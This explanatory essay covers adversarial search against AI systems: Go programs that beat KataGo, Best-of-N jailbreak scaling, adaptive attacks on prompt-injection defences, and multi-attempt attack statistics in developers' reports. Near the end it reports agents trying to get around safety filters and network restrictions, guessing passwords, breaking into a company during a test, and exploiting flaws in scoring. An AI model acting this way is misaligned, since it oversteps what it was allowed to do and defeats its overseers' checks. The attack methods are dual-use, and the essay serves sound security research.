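Someone who wants a model to fail can try many inputs, keep the ones that come closest to causing a failure, and build on them. Several studies have measured the same system's failure rate with and without such a search, and the two rates can differ greatly. An early example comes from Go, a board game that computers play much better than people.

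### A losing pattern in superhuman Go programs

In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. It had beaten ELF OpenGo, an older program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

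The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing before the result was settled, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

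They repeated the search against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unrepaired KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

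The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Ordinary opponents had no reason to play as it does. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's results against normal opponents were a fair measure of its strength in normal games, but they did not reveal this weakness.

People could learn the adversary's strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The expert also beat Leela Zero, so the weakness was more widespread than the adversary's results suggested.

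In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which such a ring was forming. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), about half as much as in its original training. It then won 47% of 400 games against the patched KataGo, still by capturing rings, when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move.

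Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the problem. They thought Go should be a favourable case for defence, because an attacker can only make legal moves and people can easily teach a beginner to avoid the trap. One of their defences alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained with. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, then beat it in 81% of games when it searched 512 positions per move. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

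The nine rounds gave KataGo some protection. When the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move, the best adversary won only 42% of games, after using 26% as much computing power as the defence. But each round mostly protected against the attack KataGo had just faced, and small changes to the ring made that attack work again.

### Repeating a request with small changes

An attack on a language model can be much cruder. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the spelling and capitalization of 159 harmful requests, trying up to 10,000 versions of each until the model gave a harmful answer. An automatic judge flagged possible successes, which the researchers checked by hand.

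Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one request (0.6%) when each request was made once in its plain form. With 100 altered versions of each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 versions, to 78%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% with one plain attempt per request to 50% with 10,000 versions, and GPT-4o reached 89%. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may resist this particular method better.

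By the simple formula for repeated attempts, 41% after 100 attempts would imply 99.5% after 1,000. The formula doesn't fit here because some requests are much harder than others. Hughes and colleagues instead fitted the curve

−ln A = a × N^(−b)

where A is the share of requests that succeed within N attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures at 100 and 10,000 attempts give an a of about 3.2 and a b of about 0.28. The curve then predicts 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000, so an attacker would need ten times as many attempts to go from 78% to 88%.

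For text requests, forecasts based on only the first 1,000 attempts missed the result at 10,000 by 4.4 percentage points on average. A developer could therefore use a small test to estimate what a more patient attacker would achieve. The estimate becomes less certain as the number of attempts grows further beyond the test, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean curve.

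The number of attempts can also be misleading. If a model always chooses the most likely next word and receives the same prompt 10,000 times, it gives the same answer 10,000 times, and the attacker has really made one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that testers report how many of the responses were different. If they were nearly all different, and k of M attempts succeeded, the first success comes on average at attempt number

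(M + 1) / (k + 1)

when the attempts are in random order. Four successes in 10,000 attempts would mean an average wait of about 2,000 attempts.

In the study by Hughes and colleagues, a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. An attacker who has found one needs about five tries on average to repeat the result, even if the first success took hundreds. A run with 100 versions on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of the requests.

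Attackers succeed even more often when they adapt to what works. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compares picking known jailbreaks at random with shifting attempts towards the ones that have succeeded so far. After the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks from the collection, both methods had only the worst ten to choose from. Across 15 models, random choice then succeeded about 20% of the time and adaptive choice about 50%.

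### Attacks designed for one defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Some of these defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or web page.

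The automated attacks generated a batch of texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best ones to write the next batch. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. The table gives three examples.

| Defence | Weaker search | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that emphasize the user's task | as low as 1% (fixed list of attacks) | over 95% |
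| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on sample attacks | 2% (fixed list of attacks) | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers, which trains the model against jailbreaks | 52% (10,000 random versions, from Hughes and colleagues) | 100% |

The weaker tests were misleading because the defences were built around similar attacks. A model that has learned to reject a list of attacks will do well when tested on that list.

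One defence, MELON, relied on keeping a second run of the model secret. It gives the model a different task in that run and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both, since that suggests the actions came from planted instructions. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know about the second run and 95% when they knew the full design. This secret protects much less than a random key because it is the same in every copy of the system, so anyone who reads the paper knows it.

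More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. People may since have lost that advantage. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded in only a small share of the same set.

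Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors isn't secure in the cryptographic sense. That is a fair standard for a claim of robustness, but someone who runs a service would also like to know whether an attack takes a minute or a month, which they can't learn from a success rate of 96%.

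### One attempt and many attempts in 2026

Some developers now report how the success rate of attacks rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63% within 100. Such figures were still unusual in spring 2026. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that only Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

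Anthropic used a newer test for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. It consists of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. The last column of the table is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

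| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Fifteen attempts raise the risk six- to elevenfold, less than they would if the attempts were independent, because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. The comparison between companies needs some caution because Anthropic ran the test itself, with extra safeguards switched off on its own models, while the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some. The attacks came from an earlier competition, so the results measure how well old attacks work on a new model. Someone who searched specifically for weaknesses in Opus 5 would presumably do better.

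GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate also depends heavily on the attacker. OpenAI trains its models on the attacks that GPT-Red finds, and Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Its failure rate in the Gray Swan test was 3.1%, about 60 times as high. The two tests used different kinds of injection, so training doesn't explain the whole gap, but KataGo similarly beat the adversaries it had trained with and lost to a new one.

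Attackers can also adapt within a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports on 15 models that Cisco tested with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals. GPT-5.4 failed 2.7% of the time with single prompts and 24.7% in conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 3.6% to 16.2%. Longer attacks aren't always more effective, since the failure rate of Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco sells security products for AI, which gives it a reason to emphasize the danger.

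### Ordinary failures and attacks on the same model

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lets readers compare how well four of the company's models handle acceptable requests with how well they resist attack. In one test, the models received harmless or dual-use requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In another, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against the models without additional safeguards.

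| Model | Acceptable requests it failed to complete | Injection attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18% | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.36% | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.45% | 0.31% | 7 of 40 |

The first column measures how often each model refused harmless requests, and the second measures how often it obeyed planted instructions. A customer who looked only at the first column would consider Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 equally good, but attacks succeeded about 12 times as often on Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was the worst of the four on acceptable requests and the best at resisting attacks. Part of the gap between the two Opus models may exist because the attacker had practised on earlier models before it attacked the newest ones.

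An average over attempts can also hide which scenarios are dangerous. In a test where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, or about 15. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and every success was in the same scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If the chance of success had been the same in every scenario, about nine of them would have had at least one success.

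### How much effort safeguards add

These results also show that defenders can make attacks much harder. In the coding test, an attacker needed an average of about 14 attempts per success against Opus 4.8 and about 180 against Opus 5. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect what the model reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. This raised the average for Opus 5 to about 560 attempts and cut the number of vulnerable scenarios from 13 to four. The probes made little difference for Mythos 5, where the attacker's success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%.

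Progress has been quick by this measure. VentureBeat reported that 78.6% of attacks on a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. Five months later, Opus 5 failed in one of 14. The scenarios and the attacker may have changed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

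Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have a harder time than its test attackers. They don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt increases the chance that someone notices. But they can practise on their own account with the same model. They can also plant a web page once and get a new attempt each time someone's agent reads it.

For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic combines the probes with a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out, so an attack has to get past both. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied attacks for 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. With both safeguards, a setup Anthropic calls auto mode, none did. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, or a single success.

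By the 3/n rule, no failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind. Anthropic says its two safeguards fail independently, which may be true for the attacks in this test, but someone looking for an attack that defeats both isn't drawing from that set. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of auto mode in Claude Code in which none of 720 attempts succeeded, and a later small, targeted test in which a security researcher reported success rates of 60% to 80%. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and the researcher had no reason to choose a similar one.

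Developers can fix a weakness quickly once they know about an attack. Help Net Security reports that one technique found by GPT-Red fooled GPT-5.1 over 95% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10%. OpenAI also counted one-sixth as many failures on its hardest test of direct injection as it had four months earlier, without any loss of ability on ordinary tasks. But collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

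It is unclear whether the defenders will eventually win. Wang and colleagues found that their attack needed more computing power for each gain in win rate after KataGo's developers trained the program to resist it. They thought that much more of this training might make exploiting the program require an impractical amount of computing power. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has conceded that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. Both could be right, since an attack can remain possible even when it takes too much effort to be worthwhile.

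### When no outsider chooses

Training can act as a search for failures even without an attacker. Developers often train a model by having it produce many answers, scoring them automatically, and making the high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, an answer that exploits the flaw earns the same reward as a good one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves a problem correctly in one of 1,000 attempts and produces a wrong answer that the checker accepts in one of 10,000. About 9% of the accepted answers are then wrong. On a harder problem, the model might find the correct answer only once in a million attempts but still produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts once in 10,000. About 99% of the accepted answers are then wrong, and training makes answers like them more common. The percentage rises because the checker has fewer correct answers to accept,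 even though it is no worse than before.

Training can find a weakness in the scoring, as it did with the first adversary trained against KataGo. The researchers rewarded it for winning under the computer rules, and it learned to end the game when those rules counted in its favour. They wanted it to find weaknesses, but researchers who study attacks on language models have to guard against the same thing. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic judges can be fooled, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure the search hadn't just exploited a scoring mistake.

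A capable agent may also look for a way around a restriction while working on a task. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it sometimes caught the model trying to get around safety filters and network restrictions. In one case, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and began guessing passwords. A group of OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

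An agent like this can cause harm without wanting to, because when something blocks its task, it tries alternatives until one works. A gap that random actions would almost never find matters much more when finding it helps the agent finish its task. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 behaved recklessly much less often than earlier models, though it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8.

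These cases may be exceptional. Most of a model's failures are probably ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date, a coding bug or a needless refusal, which neither an attacker nor the model picks for the damage they do. Average rates remain informative for such mistakes, as OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations showed.

The kind of failure isn't always clear, though. Anthropic examined more than a million records of Opus 5's training and found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. These could be ordinary mistakes, or a habit that training encouraged if the scoring gave more credit for confident guesses than for admitting doubt.

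The mix of failures can also change as models improve. Suppose a model gives 1,000 bad answers in a million, and the checker used in training catches 990 of them. Further training removes 99% of the bad answers that the checker catches and none of the others. About 20 bad answers are left, a fiftyfold improvement, but the checker now misses half of them instead of 1%. A developer who used the same checker to measure the result would count only about ten.
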